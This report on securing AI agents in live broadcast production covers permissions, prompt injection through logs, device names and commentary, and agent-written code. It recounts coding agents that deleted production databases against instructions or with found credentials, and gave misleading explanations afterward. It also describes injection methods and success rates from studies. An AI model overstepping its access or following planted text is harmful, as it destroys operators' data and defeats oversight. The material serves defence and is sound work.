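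A less carefully configured cluster exposes much more. Unless a policy forbids it, the request to start a container can include access to the server's disk, or a privileged mode that removes most of the separation between container and machine. The program can then read the credentials of every other container on that server. If the graphics system for tonight's match runs there, the caption function can read its passwords. Every step uses a granted permission, so an engineer who reads only the list of granted rights won't see the problem. It helps to write down what a hostile program could read or start with each right.

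### The confused deputy

A program with wide rights can also be tricked into using them for someone who has few. The programmer Norm Hardy described such a case in 1988 and called the program a confused deputy. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who could not change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

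A language model makes the trick easier because the request can be an ordinary sentence. In the national agencies' example, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to.

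According to Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, staff at the business software company ServiceNow talked an agent meant for routine personnel requests into changing employees' salaries during an internal security test in 2025. Cross describes the agent as having read access to salary records and attributes the result to a gap in permissions. A truly read-only account would have refused the change regardless of the model's output, so the restriction was presumably in the agent's job description and not in its account. The company ran the test on its own system, and no salaries are known to have changed outside the test.

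In the control room, the deputy might be an agent serving a freelancer who may order captions but has no access to the router. The freelancer asks the agent for Polish captions and also tells it to send the embargoed interview in studio 2 to a corridor monitor. The orchestrator receives a valid request from the agent's trusted account and makes the connection. The log shows the agent's name, which is why the agencies warn that such misuse can look legitimate and take longer to detect. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but the instruction comes from a document or device name instead of a user.

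For each job, the agent should have only the permissions common to three sets: what the requester may do, what the agent may ever do, and what the job needs. This is safer than giving the agent all the requester's rights, which would stop the freelancer but would let a caption job run with the chief engineer's full access if the chief engineer requested it. The orchestrator has to apply the rule because the language model can be manipulated into ignoring it.

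Broadcasters have not yet shown how to limit what an agent may change in a working gallery. The 2025 IBC project on AI agents for live production listed "Authorisation (how?)" among the parts of its system on a timeline slide. The question was apparently still open at the end, as the project's lessons learned include "Security & authentication: not on point, what can be intercepted?" The team said it was learning how tools talk to each other, not building a product, and it had worked part-time over three hackathons. Still, one of its agents could command vision mixers and playout devices, and another cut between cameras on a spoken instruction. A broadcaster building on this demonstration should treat authorisation as unfinished work.

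### Agents that damaged production systems

The clearest evidence on excessive rights comes from software companies. None of these agents worked in a broadcast network, and no attacker took part.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company announced that it would separate development and production databases and improve rollback, according to SFist (2025). Replit later recovered the data, according to a news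 article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin gave the agent the freeze and the approval rule as instructions in a conversation, which did not change its access to the database. The agent's later explanation was that it had panicked, and much of the coverage repeated this. A language model can generate a plausible confession that doesn't describe the actual cause, so the agent's access is the better thing to investigate.

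Blame for the AWS case is disputed. In December 2025, the company's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage in parts of mainland China after it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. An unnamed Financial Times source, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention.

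Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual changes, and said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event entirely false. It also made peer review mandatory for access to production.

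The two accounts are largely compatible. Somebody gave the role too many permissions, and according to the newspaper, the agent used them for a fix its operator may not have chosen. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same. But deleting and recreating something is a normal way to repair software, and an agent trained on such repairs may well try it on a vision mixer. In a live chain, the picture disappears as soon as the mixer is deleted. A broadcaster has much more control over the role's permissions than over how the agent tries to fix things.

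In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy used for testing. When it found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway. The command erased the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of them.

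Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and says he had no idea it could also delete production data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for a workspace or a single project, and says the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Even a project token would have allowed more than Crane wanted, since he needed it only to change domain names.

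Railway recovered the data after Crane published his account, and it changed the command so that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as was already possible in the web dashboard. Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The thread does not establish whether an agent was involved, but it illustrates a general hazard: companies tend to put their safeguards on the screens people click, while agents use the interface behind them. A broadcaster's router may require confirmation when an operator changes an on-air source from its panel, but not when software sends the same command.

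These cases are probably not isolated. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that monitor agents, and the count can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many agents were in use, so it supports only the claim that such damage happens repeatedly.

Television has one possible case of an AI agent causing this kind of damage, and the evidence for it is weak. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. The channel, TV4, blamed a person and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought TV4's first statement did not rule out AI, but Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete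 a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error with no AI involved. The deletion should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears. Whatever the cause, one account could remove a whole series, and the team has to recut it from the raw material.

### Three connections out of 60,000

Suppose the channel has 200 senders and 300 receivers, including the caption function's one output and two inputs. An agent with an unrestricted right to connect can point any receiver at any sender, giving 200 × 300 = 60,000 possible pairs. The agent needs only three for this job: programme video to the function's first input, commentary audio to its second, and the function's output to the preview monitor. Some of the other pairs would fail, such as a microphone into a video input, but many harmful ones remain.

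Limiting which receivers the agent may change provides most of the protection for viewers. If 12 of the 300 receivers belong to the on-air path, and each can connect to any of 200 senders, then 12 × 200 = 2,400 possible connections lead into that path. An agent that may change only the caption function's two inputs and the preview monitor can't make any of those connections, but it can still make 3 × 200 = 600 others. Those could still feed an embargoed interview into new code. Also restricting each receiver to one specified sender reduces the 600 connections to three.

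The NMOS authorisation specification, IS-10, can limit which receivers the agent may change, but it can't easily limit which senders the agent may connect them to. Its access tokens list which parts of a device's interface the holder may write to, and each receiver has its own address in that interface. The sender, however, is identified inside the request rather than in the address. To restrict sender-receiver pairs, the orchestrator or a small gateway in front of the devices has to check each request against a list. All requests must go through this check, because the agent could bypass the list by sending commands directly to a receiver that accepts them without a token.

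Connections are only part of the job. A full set of permissions for the captions might look like this, with kick-off two hours away.

| Stage | The agent may | It may not | The right ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the names and formats of the two source signals and the preview monitor | Browse the rest of the directory or the staff's messages | At kick-off |
| Write | Change files in one new folder of the code repository | Edit other functions, build instructions or any file that defines permissions | At kick-off |
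| Build | Submit that folder to the build system and read the result | Replace an image in the catalogue or use the build system's credentials | At kick-off |
| Deploy | Run one container at a time on a server reserved for previews, with one graphics processor and fixed memory | Stop anything it did not start, read the server's disk, use privileged mode or attach stored secrets | At kick-off |
| Connect | Make and break the three listed connections | Touch any on-air receiver, the PTP clock, alert equipment or transmission | At kick-off |

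Two details in the table are easy to get wrong. The agent must not be able to edit files that define permissions, because many companies keep those files in the same repository as their programs and apply changes automatically, so an agent that can edit them can give itself more permissions. The agent's rights must also end separately from the caption function, because an expiring credential should never cut a connection that is on air. If the producer puts the captions on air, the function has to keep running through extra time, with its own key to the translation service, after the agent can no longer change it.

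Nothing in the table lets the agent put the captions on air. A person does that at the vision mixer by selecting a source that an engineer has made available.

The guidance from six national agencies would lead to much the same limit. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A preview on a reserved server can plausibly count as such a task, but reconnecting the on-air path during a match can't, so a channel that lets an agent do so is going against this advice. The agencies also advise organisations to consider solutions other than an agent, which favours using the tested caption function from the catalogue whenever there is one.

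A sceptic could object that nobody can write such a table in advance, since the reason for using an agent is that its actions are unpredictable. In a draft from the US standards institute NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They leave the question open because the draft was a call for comments ahead of a possible demonstration project.

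For live production, the objection is only partly right. Nobody knows beforehand which libraries the caption program will need or how many versions it will go through, but the operator's request already determines which signals go in and where the result should appear. The channel can therefore let the agent work freely in its own folder and on the preview server, while strictly limiting anything that involves a signal. If the agent needs a fourth connection, it has to ask, and the unexpected request is also a useful warning.

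### Menus, short-lived credentials and separate identities

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, uses the term "excessive agency" for the fault of letting an AI agent do more than it should. It divides this fault into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The division is helpful because fixing one does not fix the others.

A fixed menu of actions limits the agent's functionality by giving it a short list of tools and no general command line. Railway offers this through its MCP server, but Abdelwahab's claim that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. A tool called "connect" that accepts any sender and any receiver still covers all 60,000 pairs, while one called "show captions on preview", with its three connections built in, covers only those three. The PocketOS agent also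 bypassed Railway's menu entirely, using a token it found on the disk to call the older interface directly. A menu limits the agent only if the computer it runs on holds no other credentials and has no other route to the equipment.

Restricting the agent to a small set of safe, specific tools makes it less flexible. Somebody has to write each tool beforehand, and the set starts to resemble the catalogue the agent was supposed to go beyond. The restriction still seems worthwhile for making connections, since live productions repeat the same few patterns. It makes less sense for writing code, where the agent needs room to experiment.

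Short-lived credentials prevent access from continuing after it is needed. For the caption job, the orchestrator issues a credential that expires at kick-off. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share between several agents, and a freelancer's forgotten login poses the same problem. Expiry does little against a mistake during the job, though, because the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds and any usable credential lasts at least that long. The equipment also has to check the credential at each request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components uses them to reach functions that should need fresh approval.

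Using separate identities for building, deploying and connecting code limits how far one failure, such as a stolen key, can spread. The build identity can read code and produce images but has no access to signals. The deployment identity can start only images that the build system has produced, and only on the preview server. The connection identity can make the three connections but can't start anything.

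This works only if the language model does not hold all the credentials. In a response to NIST's draft, Project Navi LLC proposes an arrangement for software development that puts an untrusted agent in one container, a hardened broker in a second and a privileged runner in a third. The agent requests an action, the broker checks the request against a lease (a temporary grant of a particular ability), and the runner carries it out. This is one company's proposal, presented without evidence from use, but it fits the caption job well. The broker can be a small program without a language model, which an engineer can read and test in full.

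Existing standards cover much of the identification and authorization needed. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens, which MCP already uses, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The orchestrator can use these to check which program is calling and what access it has been granted, but not to learn that receiver 47 feeds the transmitter. The channel has to label each receiver with what it feeds and keep the labels current, because a wrong label will lead to a wrong permission. According to text the PocketOS agent produced afterwards, it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. An agent could similarly guess that changing a receiver labelled "preview" would affect only the preview.

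If a channel can adopt only one of these measures at first, it should restrict what the connection credential can reach. This protects the on-air path from stolen keys, bad code and the agent's own errors, even if nobody notices the problem in time.

### What a person can usefully approve

Human approval, which vendors often offer in answer to worries about autonomy, works as a control only when the equipment cannot act without it. Lemkin had asked the agent to show every change before making it, but that rule existed only as text. Kiro normally needed two sign-offs, but the agent's inherited permissions let it bypass them. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", which the agent acknowledged before running more commands. Crane therefore wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, for instance by text message or email.

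Even when the system enforces approval, the safeguard depends on somebody reading each request. An agent that asked before each of 60 tool calls in the two hours before kick-off would interrupt the operator every two minutes, on average, in the busiest part of the evening. Evidence from other fields suggests that the operator would start approving requests without reading them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues of computerised drug-prescribing systems found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit carries over to alerts that matter.

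People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt studied browser warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but about 10 per cent of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. Design and context evidently make a large difference. Neither study concerned agents or control rooms, where the users are trained professionals, so the percentages won't transfer. Even so, a few requests with clear consequences should probably get more attention than a stream of routine ones.

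Two decisions about the caption function are worth a person's time. The first is whether the permission set matches the request, which somebody should check before the agent starts. The orchestrator should generate the list of permissions from the rights it is about to grant, because a summary by the agent may omit an important one. A line such as "Programme video to caption input 1" takes a second to check, and an unexpected fourth connection is easy to notice. The agent can then rebuild and restart the function within those limits as often as needed, without further approval.

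The second decision is whether to put the captions on air. Approval should apply to one exact version of the program, identified by a fingerprint of its container image, so that any later change cancels it. Otherwise the producer might approve the captions at 19:40 and broadcast a version the agent built at 19:50.

The person approving a change also has to understand what they are approving. Eyevinn advertised its agent connection as open to anyone "regardless of technical expertise" and gave a marketing manager as an example, but its announcement does not mention permissions or approval. A producer can judge whether captions are readable and on time, but an engineer should decide whether the container gets access to the server's disk.

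A second approver is valuable for the on-air decision because the producer also wants the captions and has promised them to somebody. Amazon similarly made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A small channel on a Saturday night may have only one person who could give the second approval, and that person may be busy mixing the match. If so, the captions should stay on the preview monitor.

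## Keeping outside text and signals from steering the agent

An agent allowed to make only three connections still chooses the server and libraries, interprets errors and decides how to fix them. It bases these decisions on text, much of which comes from people outside the channel. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which the agent treats planted text as an instruction. The evidence on such attacks comes from experiments and one well-documented compromise at a software company.

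### How a line in a log becomes an instruction

Suppose the first version of the caption function crashes. The agent asks for the error log, and the program around the language model adds the log to the vendor's standing instructions, the operator's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and generates the next action from it. An attacker therefore only needs to get a line into the log that names an older library as the usual remedy. The model may then generate a command to install that library, and the program runs the command with the agent's credentials.

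Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can receive a command separately from the values it works on, so a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers mark which text comes from the operator and which comes from tools, and they train models to give the operator priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency. Strict separation would also be hard to build because the agent needs data to influence its actions. For example, an error log is useful for repairs only if it can change what the agent does next.

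*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that needs no instruction. Tools often return records that mix reliable fields, such as an author's name filled in by the service, with fields that hold whatever a stranger typed. The attacker types text that imitates the punctuation between records, so the model reads one comment as two, the second apparently from a trusted colleague. Even with the wrong punctuation marks, the attack worked on GPT-5.2 in more than a third of trials on structured records.

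In a studio, a device's description could contain text that looks like a second directory entry and gives a false source the name of the programme feed. The agent would then connect the wrong picture while following the operator's request.

### Where outsiders' words reach the agent

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent security, treats telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own operation, as a channel that an adversary can write to. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), this is possible because a cloud service records names and request details exactly as its users supply them, so an attacker's words reach every program that reads the log. Broadcast systems have the same weakness, and they also take in some inputs that are specific to broadcasting.

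| Input | Who outside the channel can influence it | Why the agent might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Device names and stream descriptions | Anyone who controls or can register a device | To find the programme video and commentary |
| Logs and alarms | Anyone whose input can cause an error | To repair a fault |
| Captions and transcripts | Guests, and anyone near an open microphone | To check the output |
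| Web pages used as video sources | The page's owner and anyone who can post on it | To find out why a graphic is missing |
| Wire copy | News agencies and the people they quote | To get the players' names right |
| Vendor manuals | The vendor, or someone imitating its website | To learn a device's settings |
| Issue trackers | On a public project, almost anyone | To look for known faults |
| Email and chat | Any sender, and guests in a shared chat | To learn about tonight's production |

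Some products already combine these inputs with control of the media. AI assistants can control Strom, which can turn a web page into a video source. An assistant that inspects the page's code or a frame of the video reads whatever the page's owner put there. swXtch.io's AI Router also takes in Teams messages and email, and TV Tech quotes a Microsoft executive as promising that media teams can act on such data "in the moment, not after the fact". Acting that quickly leaves little time for anyone to check which messages are reliable.

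### False error messages

The most relevant experiments concern agents that diagnose faults, as the caption agent does whenever its program fails. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that look after web applications. Their simulated attacker had no privileged access to the target and knew nothing about the agent. An automated tool sent requests that were bound to fail, such as one to follow a nonexistent user, and the application copied part of each request into its error log. The planted text contained a false explanation of the fault and a matching repair, such as returning to an older program version with a known security hole.

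For the final version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent produced the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the trials. Another language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. They also tried ten conventional injections that tell a model to ignore its instructions. None worked, and the agent recognised the attack in about half of those trials. A false diagnosis is harder to recognise because it fits the agent's assigned task.

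In some trials, the agent made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the server's exact software version and adding it to the explanation. An engineer asked to approve the repair would then see accurate details that the attacker never knew.

Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a newer range of models by planting commands in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output. Each of the eight models received 32 attack texts five times, with permission to investigate and fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

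Shah's other results make it doubtful that choosing the right model solves the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged most of the texts as injections but still ran some other dangerous command in 19.4 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and ran the rest. Llama ran dangerous commands after reading 44 per cent of the harmless logs used for comparison. The rates are rough because Shah identified dangerous commands by simple pattern matching, but an agent that acts on any command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

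When Shah told the models to report their findings and not make repairs, seven of the eight ran the planted command in less than 2 per cent of trials. Llama still did so in 30 per cent. A caption agent that only diagnoses faults would therefore be much safer, but a person would have to make the repair when a match is about to start.

### How often attacks succeed against recent models

Models have become much better at resisting plainly worded injections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares eleven models on planted messages that pose as the user. In the larger of its two tests, with 949 attacks per model and no added defence, five models followed the message less than 1 per cent of the time, while the worst followed it 43.4 per cent of the time. Reflection then added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to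 treat tool results as data. The worst model's rate fell to 1.1 per cent, and the rate for Reflection's own model fell from 3.1 to 0.3 per cent with almost no loss of useful work. Any channel should have such a policy, because it has little downside.

However, Reflection used the same message template every time, while real attackers change their wording when an attack fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, so the operator would have seen an ordinary report of a finished job. One attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios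 and on nine models.

The contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. Outsiders rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. But successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, 139 attempts would give an attacker even odds of succeeding at least once. Someone who can make a public system log errors at will could make that many attempts, although a burst of strange errors should attract attention.

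### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, discovered that a stranger could exploit an agent with few rights. Cline had added the agent in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that people file on its public project page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. Instructions in a report's title could therefore take over the agent.

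The agent could not change Cline's source code or publish software, but it shared a store of temporary build files with the nightly release process, which had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the store and wait for the release process to use them.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong publishing token. Its management page showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their consent. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours.

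OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code in the release. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's account covers how an attacker could get from a report's title to the publishing credentials, but not who took the token or when. It is still strong evidence from a production system, because the company had no reason to invent such an embarrassing route.

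Cline now bars any future agent of this kind from running commands and has removed the shared store of temporary files from every process that handles publishing credentials. A broadcaster should look for similar links between its own systems. If preview functions and on-air graphics share such a store in the build system, an agent confined to preview may be able to alter what goes on air.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

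Choi and colleagues compared several defences on an agent running GPT-5.2, using 935 planted instructions and 108 attacks with false data. Even with no added defence, the planted instructions worked only 0.2 per cent of the time. The false data worked about half the time. The last column of the table shows how each defence would apply to the caption job. That column is an inference, since nobody has run this comparison in a studio.

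| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Equivalent in the caption job |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | The agent reads device records and logs as they come |
| Detector for incoming text | 50.0% | A scanner checks each log before the agent sees it |
| Second model that checks actions | 45.4% | A reviewer model asks whether each step fits the request |
| Plan fixed beforehand | 40.7% | The agent lists its steps before it opens the directory |
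| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | The orchestrator marks the genuine fields in each device record |
| Separate reader and actor | 25.0% | One model reads the logs and another calls the tools |
| Limits on each tool's inputs | 22.2% | The orchestrator refuses any unlisted receiver |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | No value taken from outside text can select a signal |

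Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but it cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 86.5 per cent with no defence to 36.5 per cent. The random codes and the input limits kept completion above 80 per cent but let through between a fifth and a third of the attacks.

**Typed and length-limited fields.** The agent can receive a record with fixed fields instead of a device's own description: an identifier from the channel's list, a resolution, a frame rate and a status such as "running" or "failed". Engineers write the labels. Pasquini and colleagues tested a similar defence for logs. They sent a harmless marker through every input they could find, saw where it appeared in the telemetry, and built templates that replace those fields with neutral labels such as "user 12". None of their earlier attacks succeeded against the templates. On 12 fault-finding tasks without an attack,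 each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the templates and 18 without them.

That is an excellent result for such a small loss, but the attackers did not adapt their texts to get past the templates. The method also misses inputs that the engineers overlooked, log messages without a regular structure, and anything that arrives through a manual or a malicious tool. It suits device records and logs because text written by outsiders rarely helps to diagnose a fault. Manuals and issue reports are useful for their free text, so the channel would have to keep copies that an engineer has read, and some would be out of date.

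A length limit alone is weak protection because a convincing false diagnosis can fit in one sentence. In one application that Pasquini and colleagues tested, the attacker could get only distorted web addresses into the telemetry, yet the attack succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. Type checks test whether a value has the right form but not whether it is true, so a false device can still declare a valid frame rate.

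**Separate models for reading and acting.** One model reads the outside text but has no tools. It returns values, such as an error type, to a second model that calls the tools and never sees the original text, so an instruction hidden in the log never reaches the model that could carry it out. The first model can still return a wrong value, which is why a quarter of the false-data attacks got through. To prevent this, strict tracking labels every value that outside text has influenced and blocks its use in sensitive actions.

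In Choi and colleagues' tests, the serious drawbacks of tracking appeared in general office tasks such as handling email and planning travel, where outside text often has to determine the action. Live production may be easier. The operator's request already fixes the three caption connections, so a strict rule for signals should have little downside.

**Fixing the plan first.** If the agent commits to its steps before it reads anything from outside, injected text can't add a fourth connection to the three planned. It can still corrupt a value within a planned step, which is why this defence stopped few false-data attacks. The plan for the captions should therefore name the exact senders and receivers. If it only says "Connect the programme feed", the agent has to look up which feed to use, and a false directory entry can mislead it.

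An exact plan can't cover repairs, because the agent doesn't know which repair it will need until something crashes. Both the plan and the permissions have to leave the agent free to rebuild.

Detectors that look for text resembling an injection perform badly on logs. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Meta's detector caught about a third of the planted instructions and none of the false data. Pasquini and colleagues found that detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of their planted diagnoses, while a third system caught 15 per cent. Shah found that Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same texts outside the log format. The detectors raised no false alarms in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, so running one does little harm as long as nobody relaxes another control because of it.

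Stripping suspicious punctuation works better but does more damage. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it cut false-data attacks on structured records to between 0 and 3 per cent, but it also broke web addresses and file paths, which lowered correct answers from over 80 per cent to about 70.

Human approval also had a weakness in these experiments. Choi and colleagues attacked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that by default ask the user before running a command. Each agent based its explanation of the request on the false record, so the request looked reasonable. An approval screen in the control room should show where each piece of information came from, using the orchestrator's records and not the agent's explanation.

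### When the commentary is the untrusted input

The caption function has to process outsiders' words to translate them. If the translator is a general language model, it could follow something a guest says as an instruction instead of translating it.

No experiment described here tested speech or translation. In the closest one, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) planted text in security logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Text that imitated the end of a log entry distorted 96 per cent of the model's summaries but only 17 per cent of its yes-or-no style classifications. Even when the model had to choose from prepared sentences, 38 per cent of summaries were wrong. Across all tasks and attack types, attacks succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average with no defence and 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence. Translation also produces free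 text, so it may be vulnerable too, although attacks that depend on fake punctuation would be harder for a guest to carry out in speech.

The translator should have no tools and return only text, and the program that draws the captions should display that text as plain characters up to a fixed length. A successful injection could then, at worst, put false or abusive words on the screen, which would be serious on air but would not affect the routing. Filtering out text that looks like an instruction would be the wrong remedy, because it could remove legitimate commentary, such as a commentator telling viewers to forget everything they saw in the first half. Translating each sentence separately would also stop a planted remark from affecting later captions, but it would make the translation worse, because the model could no longer tell which player "he" refers to.

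The commentary can also reach the agent through error messages, because a program that fails on a particular sentence often copies that sentence into the message. The agent then reads the guest's words as part of a fault report, and unlike the translator, it has tools. The orchestrator should therefore return only an error code, a time and a line number to the agent, and keep the full message in a file for engineers. The orchestrator has to enforce this itself, because the agent wrote the caption program and may have made it log everything.

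The agent can test with a recording the channel made beforehand. Some faults will appear only with the live match's crowd noise or an unfamiliar surname, and an engineer will have to open the file to find them. As kick-off approaches, the engineer may be tempted to paste the failed sentence into the agent's chat, where the model would receive it as part of the operator's request.

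## Checking the code the agent writes

Even if no outsider reaches the agent, the caption program it writes may be unsafe to run. The agent can make an ordinary programming mistake, or somebody may have tampered with the language model so that it writes harmful code. The program may also pass the channel's tests without translating anything, because the agent found an easier way to pass them. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others. For example, a security scanner won't detect fake captions. A producer would notice them at once but can't see a missing password.

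Researchers don't appear to have tested the security of agent-written media functions. Their measurements come from web applications and open-source software, so the results are better evidence of which mistakes agents make than of how often those mistakes would appear in a caption function.

### Mistakes that matter in a media function

Software that reads video has long been prone to memory errors. Each frame begins with a header that gives its width, height and format, and the program uses these values to handle the data that follows. If a caption program written in C reserves memory for the channel's 1,080-line format but copies as many lines as the header specifies, a 2,160-line frame will overwrite memory beyond the reserved area. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who crafts the frame carefully may be able to overwrite data that control what the program does next, and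 so run their own commands. Languages such as Python and Rust prevent most of these errors. But at 50 frames a second a function has only 20 milliseconds to process each frame, and the fast libraries it calls are often written in C or C++, where these errors can still occur.

A simpler mistake is to leave a control interface without a login. The agent will probably give the caption function a small web page for setting the delay and text size. If the page doesn't require a password, the operator will see only a convenient page, but anyone who can reach it over the network can move or hide the captions, and perhaps type their own.

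Programs can also build commands from untrusted text. To convert the commentary audio, the caption function may start FFmpeg, a widely used media tool, with a command that includes the stream's name. If the function inserts the name directly into the command text, a name containing a semicolon and a second command makes the computer run both the original command and the added one. This resembles prompt injection but involves no language model. The finished program executes the planted text each time it runs, even after the agent's rights have expired. The standard remedy is to pass the name as a separate argument, which the operating system never interprets as a command.

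### How often agents make them

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. It removed the code around each vulnerability, and the agents had to write the missing code once as individual functions, once as whole files and once as a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and then tried an attack on it.

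Five of the six models produced working code in about 90 per cent of tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often produced code that was both working and secure, in 25.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 16.4 to 24.7 per cent for the others. The table pools all six models. The examples from the caption job are inferences.

| Weakness | How it could appear in the caption function | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
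| Memory safety | An oversized frame overwrites other data | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | An uploaded word list lands outside its own folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | A stream's name runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | A settings file starts a program when the function reads it | 19.0% |
| Access control | The control page needs no login | 18.3% |
| Input validation | A delay of minus ten seconds freezes the captions | 14.6% |
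| Requests to addresses an outsider chose | A link to a font makes the function contact the router | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | An error page shows the translation service's key | 0.7% |

The last two rows are based on few successes, about three in 126 attempts and one in 144, but the order makes sense. A careful programmer checks the size of a frame anyway, but a request for captions doesn't specify who may open the control page or which details an error message should leave out, so the agent has to think about how people will use and attack the program.

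Insecure code can still pass functional tests. In one attempt, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild a component that imports settings from an archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a fault with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, because the function it used to read the files could create any program object named in a file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer function from the same library.

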